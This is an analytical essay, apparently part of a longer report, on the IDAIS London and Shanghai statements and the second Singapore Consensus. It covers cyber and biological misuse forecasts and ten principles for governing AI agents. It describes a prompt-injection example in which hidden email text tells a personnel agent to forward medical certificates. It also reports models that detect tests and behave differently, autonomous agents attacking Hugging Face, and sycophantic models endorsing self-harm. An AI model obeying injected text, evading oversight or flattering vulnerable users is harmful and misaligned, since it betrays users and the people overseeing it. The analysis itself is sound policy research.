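The Shanghai signatories also returned to the red lines from the Beijing meeting. They wanted "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, which Concordia AI describes as lines for *behaviour*. That would settle whether the lines apply to a model's capabilities or only to its behaviour, which the Beijing list left open. Under a behavioural rule, a company may keep a model that is able to copy itself, as long as the model never does.

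A rule that forbids behaviour rather than capability is more practical, since almost any very capable model will be able to do something alarming. But regulators can confirm a violation only after it has happened, and may not be able to even then if the forbidden action is deception. So they would still need tests of capability and propensity as early warnings, even though neither would count as a violation.

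Verifiability is the harder requirement. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's commentary on a Tsinghua University website, calls for scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should provide before release, and how outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets or the model's weights. Dong adds that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics from the technology entirely. Somebody still has to decide where to draw the lines and where the test data come from. Chinese and American tests for manipulation, for example, might well define it differently.

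An international body would support the red lines. IDAIS says it would coordinate standards and verification, while the article on NetEase describes it as a permanent body for global oversight. These roles are quite different, because a coordinator helps national authorities agree, whereas an overseer can tell them that they have failed. IDAIS's description is more reliable and closer to what the Venice signatories proposed.

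The day after the dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang announced that China wanted to set up a global AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai. Its stated goals were cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, and better coordinated governance. They did not include verifying red lines. Concordia AI found that too few details were public to judge the organisation's likely impact.

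### Research on systems that are safe by design

The last Shanghai demand was for research on AI that is "safe by design", with safety built in from the start instead of added later. Companies now usually train a model on a large amount of text first, then train it to refuse harmful requests. Further training can remove the refusals, as the researchers in Shanghai and Santa Barbara had shown in 2023 with 100 malicious examples, whereas a model that was safe by design would have no separate safety training to undo.

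It isn't clear how much existing work meets that description. At the World AI Conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a set of projects called SafeWork. One of them applies formal verification, or mathematical proof, to code written by AI agents. This is close to the idea, but it covers the code a model writes, not the model itself. Another project, a reasoning model called SafeWork-R1, gets its safety from reinforcement learning after the main training, which on a strict reading is still an addition.

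Safe design would also take years, but the signatories were warning about systems that already existed. Governments would have to rely on assurance and red lines for those systems, despite the difficulty of testing a model that may detect that it is being tested.

### The London forecast

The fifth dialogue took place from 17 to 19 April 2026 at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The full text appears in English and in an official Chinese translation in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice on preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society.

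Ten days before the meeting, Anthropic had restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in software (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The London signatories did not name the model, but they probably had it in mind when they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system and browser".

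They said AI changes the danger from malicious people by lowering the "floor", so that people with less skill can cause harm, and raising the "ceiling", so that skilled people can cause more. Attacks that shut down a hospital, a water supply or an electrical grid once needed an organisation with a lot of money and experts. AI agents add speed and scale, because one person can run many of them at once.

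From this, the signatories forecast that on current trajectories non-state actors "with minimal capacity will gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. A footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. Because preparation had lagged, the signatories expected some damage whatever governments did, but they thought urgent action could keep it "below societal-scale".

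The forecast is useful because it can be checked by a known date. The Ditchley Park signatories had warned of an existential risk "in the coming decades", and the Beijing signatories of catastrophe "within our lifetimes". Nobody can check those warnings for a long time. The forecast was also bold, given how quickly the field may be changing. In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum (2026), after consulting researchers and funders in ten countries, wrote that what it takes to attack critical software was changing "faster than anyone can track". If so, a one-year forecast needs wide margins of error, and the signatories gave none.

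"Certain" state-level capabilities could mean one technique or most of what an intelligence agency can do, and gaining access to a capability is different from using it. The Chinese and English texts also differ in several places. In the English, some damage is "likely", and so is significant damage in the coming year. In the Chinese, some damage is now "hard to avoid", but significant damage in the coming year only "may" happen. Near the end, the stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. Neither pair of figures is based on an estimate, and both are best read as meaning "a great deal".

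### The record up to December 2026

Models had the capability by early December, less than eight months into the forecast year. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

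The models achieved that result under favourable conditions. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no defenders were at work, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal with an ordinary account would face safeguards, and a hospital with a good security team might notice the attack. The test shows that whoever controls the model can now get the skill of an expert team very cheaply, but not everyone has that control yet.

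Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. From June onwards, whether unskilled attackers had the capability depended largely on how well such safeguards worked, and the London signatories considered those in place in April "far from adequate". Attackers can also use open-weight models and strip out their safeguards, though the best of these models trail the best closed ones by some months.

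The April signatories claimed that Mythos Preview was better at both finding and exploiting flaws, but there is reason for some caution about this evidence. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concluded that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

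None of these events involved a person with few skills using AI to shut down a hospital or power grid, which would settle the matter. The capability forecast has held up well, and the access forecast, which runs until April 2027, looks plausible.

The year's most striking attack, on Hugging Face, doesn't fit the forecast. The attackers were AI agents in a test run by a leading company, and no malicious person was directing them. Checking customers' identities, one of the main London proposals, would not have stopped them. The London signatories had mentioned loss of control only at the end, among the "broader set of risks ahead", although several of them had written in Shanghai that some systems already undermined control. The two texts are compatible if full loss of control is further off than its early signs. But the Hugging Face attack suggests that autonomous AI and cyberattacks are connected,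 and that a government preparing for one should prepare for the other.

### Biology and the trial with novices

The signatories expected biological misuse to follow the same pattern "on a slower timeline". They were more cautious about this prediction, saying that AI *may* soon let far more people attempt biological attacks that could cause mass casualties, whereas unskilled attackers *will* gain cyber capabilities within a year. The difference makes sense because a software attack can run wherever there is a computer and is easily copied, while a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

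Their evidence was mostly about AI systems' knowledge. They wrote that in two years, frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and finding out why an experiment had failed. They concluded that this was putting "lower-level biological capabilities within reach of non-experts". That conclusion also depends on whether non-experts can turn good instructions into successful laboratory work.

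Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to have either access to AI language models or only the internet. The novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, modelled on the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

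| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the task with the clearest gap | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76). No single task showed a significant difference either, though cell growth came close (p = 0.06). But the AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

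Because so few people finished, the main result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent range of about minus 9 to plus 6 percentage points for AI's effect on completion. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 per cent to almost 13, but about seven novices in eight would still have been unable to do the work.

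The London signatories wrote that AI systems, "as of mid-2025", could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The date suggests that they had this trial in mind. As a summary of the trial, their statement is defensible but selective, because it includes the result that supports their argument and omits that AI made no significant difference to whether non-experts finished the work. The Chinese text makes the stronger claim that AI systems have *already helped* non-specialists complete some steps.

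The trial is limited evidence against the signatories' concerns, because its models were already most of a year old when the London meeting began, and AI had improved quickly. Hong and colleagues also tested only novices, so their results don't show what a trained biologist could do with AI that designs new organisms. The signatories were at least as worried about that risk, and they pointed out that models trained on genetic sequences had already generated new organisms that could live.

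Later company assessments fit the slower timeline. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as reaching the company's threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons. In November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, for help with novel ones. The London signatories did not want governments to rely on developers' judgements of their own products. But together with the trial, these assessments suggest that in early 2026 the worry about biology was based on what models might soon be able to do, while the worry about cyberattacks was based on what they could already do.

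### What London asked for

The signatories called their measures "necessary but not sufficient" and listed them separately for each domain. Several aim to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from attackers until defenders have caught up.

**Critical infrastructure.** The signatories called on governments to urgently strengthen hospitals, grids and similar systems, with help from national cybersecurity agencies and the companies that run those systems. In the longer term, they wanted governments to fund replacing outdated software and translating code into "memory-safe" languages, which prevent a common type of error that lets attackers take over a program. They also recommended AI for defence and formal verification. These measures also work against human hackers, so they would be worth having even if the forecast proved wrong.

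The signatories wanted each leading AI jurisdiction to be able to test frontier systems itself for cyber and biological risks. Neither China nor the United States would have to trust the other's laboratories, though their results might differ. For biology, they wanted tiers of oversight similar to biosafety levels, which classify laboratories by how dangerous their organisms are. Authorities would get early access to the riskiest models so that decisions are "not left to developers alone".

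Governments and developers should agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A legal compact would back these thresholds, since the signatories did not think voluntary commitments were enough. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a program that hospitals use, and the program's maker can repair 80 a week. If defenders get the model ten weeks before everyone else, attackers will find 200 flaws instead of 1,000, though a hospital that never installs the updates will still have all 1,000. A delay also helps only until another developer releases an equally capable model, so a shared rule works better than one company's restraint.

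**Access controls.** The signatories proposed that vetted defenders receive the most capable hacking models first. Later customers would have to prove who they are, and developers would monitor for misuse while protecting privacy. For biology, only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have access to the most dangerous capabilities and datasets until broader defences are ready. Anthropic had just followed much the same plan by releasing Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

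**Filtering of training data.** Developers of open-weight models can't check who their users are or monitor what they do. The signatories therefore wanted developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the data before training, so that users could extract less of it from the model. They acknowledged that this only slows the spread of such knowledge. Someone with the missing data can train the model on it later, so they also asked governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen datasets. The first Singapore Consensus had noted that leaving out harmful material sometimes makes a model less safe.

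Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious ones. The London statement calls comprehensive, compulsory screening "an immediate priority". This is perhaps its best proposal, because screening works whichever AI model an attacker used, and even if they used none. But it is a weakest-link problem of the kind Blomquist and colleagues described, since an attacker will order from whichever company doesn't check. Comparison with known pathogens will also be less reliable against a new design that resembles none of them, which is what the signatories feared most.

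The statement also calls on states to share information about threats and to invest in detecting and containing outbreaks, especially in regions with weak biosecurity. It adds that this research should avoid advancing offensive capabilities as a side effect.

Their main request was simpler, that states recognise a common threat and commit to preventing it. The Chinese text adds that they should do so together. The idea was acceptable in Beijing, at least in general terms. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the Shanghai conference that July, treats frontier AI as a possible threat to critical infrastructure. A commentary on a Tsinghua University website says the statement also emphasised cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist and extremist groups. Rival governments can agree on this fairly easily because the footnote about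 non-state actors does not cover the governments' own hackers.

### Near-term risks and present harms

In the London statement, the signatories' timescale had moved from decades to months, and they declared that cyberattacks using AI "are already upon us". These near-term risks, meaning ones that people expect soon, were still different from the present harms that critics wanted attention for in 2023. Those harms already had victims, such as people jailed because of a faulty face-recognition system.

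Common Dreams quoted the 2023 preprint by Bengio, Hinton and others, which distinguishes two tasks: "address ongoing harms and anticipate emerging risks". The London text is almost entirely about anticipating emerging risks, even though the first attacks had already begun.

The London signatories differ from the critics more over who does the harm than over when it happens. If a criminal uses AI to shut down a clinic's computers today, the patients suffer a present harm. The three-level scale has no row for this case, because its eight rows come from the earlier dispute, so it somewhat understates the signatories' concern with existing victims. As at Ditchley Park, the signatories had malicious outsiders in mind. Identity checks would not stop the employers, landlords and police forces in Bender and Hanna's examples, because those customers would pass them.

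The London dialogue's stated aim was also limited to keeping damage below the scale of a whole society. That aim could be met even if one clinic closed or hiring software unfairly rejected any number of applicants.

The 2025 discussion in Athens, which The Future Society reported on, went beyond these dangers to consider red lines against mass manipulation, the psychological exploitation of users, and AI that controls critical infrastructure on its own. The London dialogue's concern about infrastructure was attack from outside, whereas an operator could willingly give an AI the kind of control discussed in Athens.

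| Harm | Shanghai statement (2025) | London statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | absent | absent |
| Labour | absent | absent |
| Privacy | absent | named |
| False information | absent | absent |
| Sexual abuse imagery | absent | absent |
| Mental health | absent | absent |
| Environmental cost | absent | absent |
| Concentration of power | absent | absent |

As with the Beijing red line, Shanghai's concern with deception doesn't count as false information. Privacy counts as "named" for London because the signatories asked for safeguards when companies monitor their users. These safeguards limit a side effect of the signatories' own proposal, but they go further than the first Singapore Consensus did on the same practice. Some of the infrastructure measures would also protect privacy, since measures that make a hospital harder to shut down usually make its patient records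 harder to steal.

The London signatories feared that capabilities "previously concentrated in states" were spreading to everyone else, the opposite of the worry about concentration of power. They proposed restricting the strongest models to users whom companies and governments approve. It is hard to object to that for pathogen design. But small companies and independent researchers also need hacking ability to find flaws in their own software, so the restriction would give a few developers and states a say in who may defend themselves, and the signatories did not propose any way to appeal.

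## May to July 2026: the second Singapore Consensus

Singapore hosted its second scientific conference on AI safety on 18 and 19 May 2026, a month after the London dialogue. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Singapore's digital minister had said she hoped the conference would update the 2025 research priorities and expected it to discuss multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work together.

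The second report came out in July and kept the first report's structure and its idea of areas of mutual interest. Casper and Mindermann, two of its three lead writers, made societal resilience a fourth research area. A companion report covers the management of AI agents, and a new guide for policymakers groups the research under seven problems a government might want to solve. One of the seven is child safety and image-based abuse, and another is mental health and consumer protection. The first report had covered most of these two topics in a single sentence about field tests.

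### Societal resilience as a fourth area

If a criminal tries to use AI to attack a town's water company, prevention means the model refuses to help, and control means the developer notices the attempt and blocks it. Societal resilience is how well society copes if both fail, including how fast the company can repair its software, whether its staff can run the pumps by hand, and whether anyone warns the next town. Casper and Mindermann made resilience a separate area because a year of growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough.

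Part of the change is a reorganization of existing material. In 2025 the control area included both resilience and the monitoring of AI across society, as *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes. The first report already covered labels for AI-generated images, ways to identify AI agents and shared incident records. The second adds preparations for particular threats, such as faster software repairs and the screening of DNA orders, and focuses much more on what companies do with AI before releasing it.

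Developers use their most capable models internally first, with no outside supervision, and some of the most important uses never become public. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to measure how far AI has taken over AI research. Useful measures would include the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of people, and whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work. They also suggest secure systems that would let authorities learn about internal uses that cross a regulatory threshold.

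With practice, people get better at preparing for disasters, but they have few chances to practise. The second Singapore Consensus therefore argues, much as Brauner and Chan had in TIME, that managing today's harms helps with larger ones.

Shared incident reporting is one of a few measures recommended for all seven problems. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot of such reporting on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said that the lessons of serious incidents should not stay within one country or company.

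### Ten principles for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as editing files, sending messages or giving work to other agents, with little or no supervision. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing this risk. It draws on company documents, research papers and official guidance from China, the United States, Singapore and the European Union to identify practices that appear independently in several of these sources.

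An imaginary case shows how the principles fit together. A company's personnel office uses an agent to handle sick leave. The agent reads employees' emails, files their medical certificates, updates a calendar and writes replies. A stranger sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward every certificate to an outside address. This trick, called prompt injection, works when an agent fails to distinguish its employer's instructions from other text it reads.

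Three of the principles apply when developers design the agent. Under *least privilege*, the agent may open the leave folder and the calendar while it handles a request, but not the payroll, and it needs explicit permission for anything more. Developers can enforce this by limiting which files the agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. If it can send attachments only to colleagues, the certificates stay inside the company even if the trick works. *Traceable identity* gives the agent its own credentials, so the mail server attributes its actions to the agent acting on behalf of the personnel officer, not to the officer. *Auditability* requires a tamper-resistant log from which an investigator can reconstruct what the agent read and did. The log will also contain medical details, so the office has to guard it as carefully as the certificates.

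Before release, *validated deployment* means testing the whole agent with its tools and giving it only as much freedom as the results justify. The office could start with a mailbox of messages from invented employees, then let the agent draft replies for a person to send. For *adversarial resilience*, testers try hidden instructions on the agent, and they keep testing because attackers find new methods. *Multi-agent stability* concerns failures that arise between agents. Suppose the office's agent misreads a return date and passes it to an insurer's agent, which stops the employee's sick pay. A bank's agent then reports a missed loan payment. The insurer's and bank's agents both acted correctly on the information they had.

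Specialist firms could do some of this testing. Teo announced a scheme to accredit them on the first day of the conference, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The firms would need to work in languages other than English. Participants from 14 countries looked for data leaks in AI applications for the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* from Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute. They found that security was inconsistent and that protections in other languages were inadequate. Singapore AISI has also worked with its Korean counterpart to test whether agents can complete routine tasks without leaking data.

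*Runtime assurance* means checking that the agent still behaves at work as it did in the tests, using a monitor that doesn't rely on the agent's account. Agents with a memory need this most, because a false instruction they store can affect what they do days later. *Interruptibility* requires a stop control that the agent can't tamper with and, where possible, a way to undo what it did. For example, the office can restore a deleted certificate, but it can't recall one that a stranger has downloaded. *Legibility* means that people can understand why the agent acted as it did, which even a complete log doesn't guarantee.

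The last principle, *human oversight*, reserves important decisions for people. If the agent takes 200 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the personnel officer will spend an hour and forty minutes a day on approvals and will probably stop reading them. Anthropic and Perplexity have identified this "approval fatigue" as a weakness. The companion report describes a growing preference for asking people only about actions that are risky, irreversible or unusual. Under that approach, the agent would ask before sending a medical certificate to an unknown address, which meets all three criteria.

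The principles taken from ordinary computer security, such as least privilege, are the most mature, but the writers found much less to draw on for systems of many agents. When several companies adopt the same practice, it shows they think it sensible, but not that it works. Customers also have to use the controls they are given. The companion report quotes Huawei's cloud division, which warns its customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

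The ten principles deal with agents that malfunction or that somebody has compromised or misused. The writers acknowledge that the principles don't address agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goal, or harm to people with no part in an agent's operation. For example, a personnel office might tell its agent to refer anyone with frequent absences for discipline, with a manager approving each referral. Employees with chronic illnesses would suffer most, even if the office followed all ten principles.

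### Misuse, open-weight models and oversight

Casper and Mindermann call three priorities critical because of events in the preceding year. One is preventing misuse and limiting the damage when prevention fails. They report steep growth in misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. New models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. This is good news if defenders repair the flaws before attackers use them, so Casper and Mindermann want research on faster repairs and harder tests of hacking ability. On biological and chemical weapons, they share the London signatories' concerns and ask for more studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker.

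Safeguards on closed models do not solve the problem. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in use. But developers have made such attacks take much more work, which may deter casual criminals, though not patient ones.

Open-weight models, another of the three priorities, were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. So if a company finds that its newest model is dangerous and adds safeguards, society has about a year at most before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its protections. The second Singapore Consensus considers careful selection of training data the best protection so far. In one experiment it cites, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models protected by methods applied after training.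 Nobody yet knows which other abilities this works for.

Methods that make a trained model "unlearn" something are weaker, and the best withstand only several hundred steps of retraining. This seems better than in the first report, where a few dozen steps often defeated protections, but it would hardly stop a determined user. The second Singapore Consensus also recommends that developers retrain a model for harmful purposes before releasing it, to find out the worst it could do, and notes that this is uncommon.

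The second Singapore Consensus states that some models would be dangerous only if released openly, while others would pose major risks either way. It does not conclude that developers should keep all models closed, because outside researchers can study open-weight models more easily and a closed model may concentrate power in the company that owns it.

The remaining priority concerns AI systems that resist testing and oversight. Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, a problem already raised in Shanghai. Since then, developers have handed more oversight to AI, including parts of their safety testing, although nobody has verified that the supervising systems are trustworthy. Casper and Mindermann propose research that includes more realistic tests, ways to check automated oversight, and secure access for outside examiners.

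The second Singapore Consensus also warns, unusually for a research agenda, that better methods for overseeing very capable systems could help companies build systems that people can't monitor. Some research may therefore count as safety work without making anyone safer, which is another reason to be careful with the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety.

### Child safety and image abuse

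Casper and Mindermann give two figures on abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse online, reported that photorealistic AI videos appearing to show such abuse increased by over 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported that 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

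An increase of 26,000 per cent means about 261 times as many videos, but Casper and Mindermann don't give the starting number, so the rise could be from ten videos to 2,610 or from a thousand to 261,000. The count may also depend on how hard people looked. UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million victims is a better indication of how many people suffer because it counts children instead of files. It is presumably an estimate from surveys, which would miss children who said nothing or never learned that the images existed. There is no corresponding figure for adults, although the guide's heading covers them too.

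The writers blame the growth on open models that can produce realistic video and on commercial services without effective safeguards. They ask for research and shared tools of several kinds:

- filters, shared between companies, that remove abuse material from training data
- methods that take away a model's ability to "nudify" people, meaning to make fake nude images of them, and that still work after someone modifies the model
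- better detection and labelling of AI-generated images, with common standards
- measurement of how often the abuse happens and what it does to children

The second item is a real advance on the 2025 report, which mainly offered labels, because it prevents harm to the victim by keeping the model from making the image. The shared filters should also be easy to agree on. The second Singapore Consensus describes them as an area of mutual interest, because no developer benefits from having such material in its training data.

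But research may not be what these children need most. According to the guide, the science is "comparatively mature", and the main obstacles concern standards, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. Most reputable companies' closed models already refuse requests for such images. A company that leaves out an available filter needs a law or pressure from customers to make it act, but the report excludes policy research. The list also has nothing on getting images taken down or helping the children in them.

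Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had predicted some of the year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce them, but that market incentives alone did not prevent the incidents. They respond in part by asking, as a research question, why companies fail to apply safeguards that already exist.

### Mental health and consumer protection

The main worry about mental health is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect how sycophantic a version of its GPT-4o model had become, and after release the model endorsed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The usual safety tests check for harmful answers to harmful requests, so they can easily miss sycophancy.

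Casper and Mindermann give no number for this harm comparable to UNICEF's. They write that language models "have been involved in suicides" and have supported vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that sycophantic behaviour has led to psychosis and even suicide. That claim needs more evidence, since many people who use chatbots were already ill, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. One of the three works they cite for it, by Yeung and colleagues, simulates such cases, which can show how a model responds to a deluded user but not how often users come to harm.

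They do describe a low-effort way to get earlier warnings. Dai and colleagues analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before major news outlets reported the problem. Forum posts are not diagnoses, and a trend is easier to spot once one knows it mattered. Still, a company following the forum might have noticed in time to investigate.

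The guide lists five kinds of work. Researchers should find ways to measure and prevent sycophancy, and developers should screen models quickly and broadly for unknown problems before release. The list also keeps the gradual real-world trials from the 2025 report. While a model is in use, companies should watch for users who may be vulnerable. They should also give staff a clear way to raise concerns and report incidents. The term "consumer protection" is broader than the section's contents, since the list doesn't cover fraud, prices or misleading sales.

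It is hard to detect vulnerable users without raising many false alarms. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1,000 are at serious risk. A monitor that notices 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 900 people who need help and 9,990 who don't, so about one alert in twelve will be right. The errors do little damage if each alert gives the user a helpline number, but they could do a great deal if it leads to a call to the police. As in 2025, the Singapore Consensus asks for few false positives but doesn't mention the other users' privacy.

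### The people who don't use generative AI

Many victims of AI never use it. A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude image of her may not have an account with any AI service, and a study that recruits only users would then miss her. Casper and Mindermann write that research on AI's effects must consider under-represented people, including an estimated 6.8 billion who do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion who do not use the internet. Their conclusion repeats both numbers and admits that much of the world is absent from the conversation the report joins. It adds that contributors from only some parts of the world drafted the report, in English.

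The 6.8 billion figure, cited to an online tracker of AI adoption, would be roughly four in five people alive. The 3.7 billion figure comes from a United Nations page that the reference list marks as undated, so it may be some years old. The admission matters more than the exact numbers, and the IDAIS statements contain nothing like it. However, it has few practical consequences in the report. The report asks for "inclusion" in research on AI's effects, but it doesn't propose studying people who don't use AI or suggest how they could influence the priorities.

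### Harms that still have no programme

A search of the 2026 report gives these readings on the three-level scale, next to those for 2025.

| Harm | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | absent | named | "systematic biases" and "equality", in passing |
| Labour | named | named | a topic for field tests, and a company's study of labour markets |
| Privacy | named | named | a difficulty in tracking use, and a reason to restrict agents |
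| False information | research priority | research priority | honesty, and identifying AI-generated content |
| Sexual abuse imagery | named | research priority | its own list in the guide |
| Mental health | named | research priority | its own list in the guide |
| Environmental cost | absent | absent | "environment" only as an agent's surroundings |
| Concentration of power | named | named | market concentration, and an argument about open-weight models |

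The second Singapore Consensus barely names discrimination. The word doesn't appear, but "systematic biases" comes up in a warning about research on whose values AI should follow. Casper and Mindermann write that technical ways of balancing people's views can distract from deeper problems of bias and social power, yet they propose no work on bias. Bender, Hanna and others had argued in 2023 that talk of extinction was a similar distraction.

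Labour is a closer call. The second Singapore Consensus says that effects on work and equality are hard to study, and it makes understanding such "diffuse" effects, as a group, a priority. It doesn't specify what to measure about jobs or pay, so the table gives labour the lower rating. The paper also doesn't mention data labellers, although one contributor works for Scale AI, which built its business on data labelling.

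Privacy could also be rated higher, because several of the controls for agents would keep private data from leaking. The lower rating reflects the lack of any research on surveillance or on the personal data that companies collect for training.

Concentration of power gets more attention than in 2025. The second Singapore Consensus mentions it as a drawback of closed models and lists checks on power among the things that better technical tools won't bring about. Both remarks leave the problem to others, which is consistent with the report's exclusion of policy. That exclusion doesn't justify neglecting environmental impact, since measuring and reducing a model's energy use are technical problems. The report opens by comparing the year's investment in AI to the output of a top-30 national economy, but it does not consider how much electricity or water the equipment this investment pays for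 will need.

### Why two present harms moved up

The second Singapore Consensus gives a rise in incidents as the reason. The timing supports this explanation, because cheap, realistic video and the reported suicides both drew attention around or after the time of the first report. Both harms are also easy to attribute to general-purpose AI, which is the report's subject.

Incidents can't explain the whole pattern, though, because biased decisions and badly paid data work were already harming people when the critics objected to the pause letter. Sudden growth may be what the two promoted harms have in common. A harm that continues at the same rate every year produces no new event for a report to cover, however many victims it has.

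The London statement also suggests that incidents aren't sufficient. Its signatories met a month before the Singapore conference, after much the same news, and mentioned neither harm. Bengio, Yao and Zhang were involved in both. But the London meeting was about attacks on society, and that narrower purpose could by itself explain the difference, regardless of who attended.

The other main explanation is a change in contributors. The 2026 list includes people who work on AI's social effects, such as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab. They may not have asked for the new lists, though, and others may have asked in 2025. The lead writers may have had more influence than any of the hundred or so participants, because they prepared the draft that everyone else responded to. Casper has published on the safety of open-weight models, which the report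 links to abuse imagery. The government may also have influenced the agenda. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) described AI's effects on how people learn, use public services and form opinions, a broader concern than catastrophe.

Dated drafts would help distinguish between these explanations. If the list on child safety was in the first draft, the participants in May didn't introduce it, and the next place to look would be the writers and the documents they started from. If it appeared only after written comments, the comments would show who wanted it and whether they cited incidents as the reason.

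Repeated ratings would be better still. Suppose a hundred contributors had rated the importance of mental health from 1 to 5 in each year, and the average rose from 2.5 to 3.5. Half of the 2026 group had also taken part in 2025. If those fifty people's average rose from 2.5 to 3.5 and the newcomers also averaged 3.5, events probably changed people's minds. If the fifty stayed at 2.5 and the newcomers averaged 4.5, the overall average would still be 3.5, but the rise would be due to the change in who took part.

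A third report could provide another test of what drives the agenda. If a scandal over biased hiring software broke in 2027 and much the same people then gave discrimination its own list, that would be good evidence that incidents do. If discrimination became a higher priority without a scandal, after the organisers had invited more people who study it, the change in contributors would be the more likely cause.

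## Who was at the table

Child safety and mental health moved up in the second Singapore Consensus, possibly because different people contributed to it. The published lists of names let us check how much the groups changed from one text to the next, and how much all eight texts depend on the same few people.

### Counting the names

CHAI published the names and posts of the Ditchley Park signatories. The IDAIS website shows who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and the Shanghai names come from a copy of that website. Bengio and colleagues listed their institutions at the top of the *Science* paper, and both Singapore reports begin with a list of contributors. Tsinghua University names only four of the London participants, the founders Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

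The table counts each person once per text, under the first current post listed for them at the time. Places are where the institution is based, not the person's nationality. State laboratories and academies count with nonprofits, while ministries, regulators, AI safety institutes and international organisations count as government. The table counts a person's field only if their listed posts name one. The field counts leave out the *Science* paper and the Singapore reports because most of their entries give only an institution.

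| | Ditchley Park 2023 | Beijing 2024 | *Science* 2024 | Venice 2024 | Singapore 2025 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 | Singapore 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as | signatories | signatories | authors | signatories | contributors | signatories | attendees | contributors |
| **Names** | **19** | **25** | **25** | **33** | **113** | **32** | **4** | **120** |
| China | 4 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 14 | – | 22 |
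| United States and Canada | 9 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 48 | 11 | – | 38 |
| Europe | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 23 | 3 | – | 14 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 21 | 0 | – | 32 |
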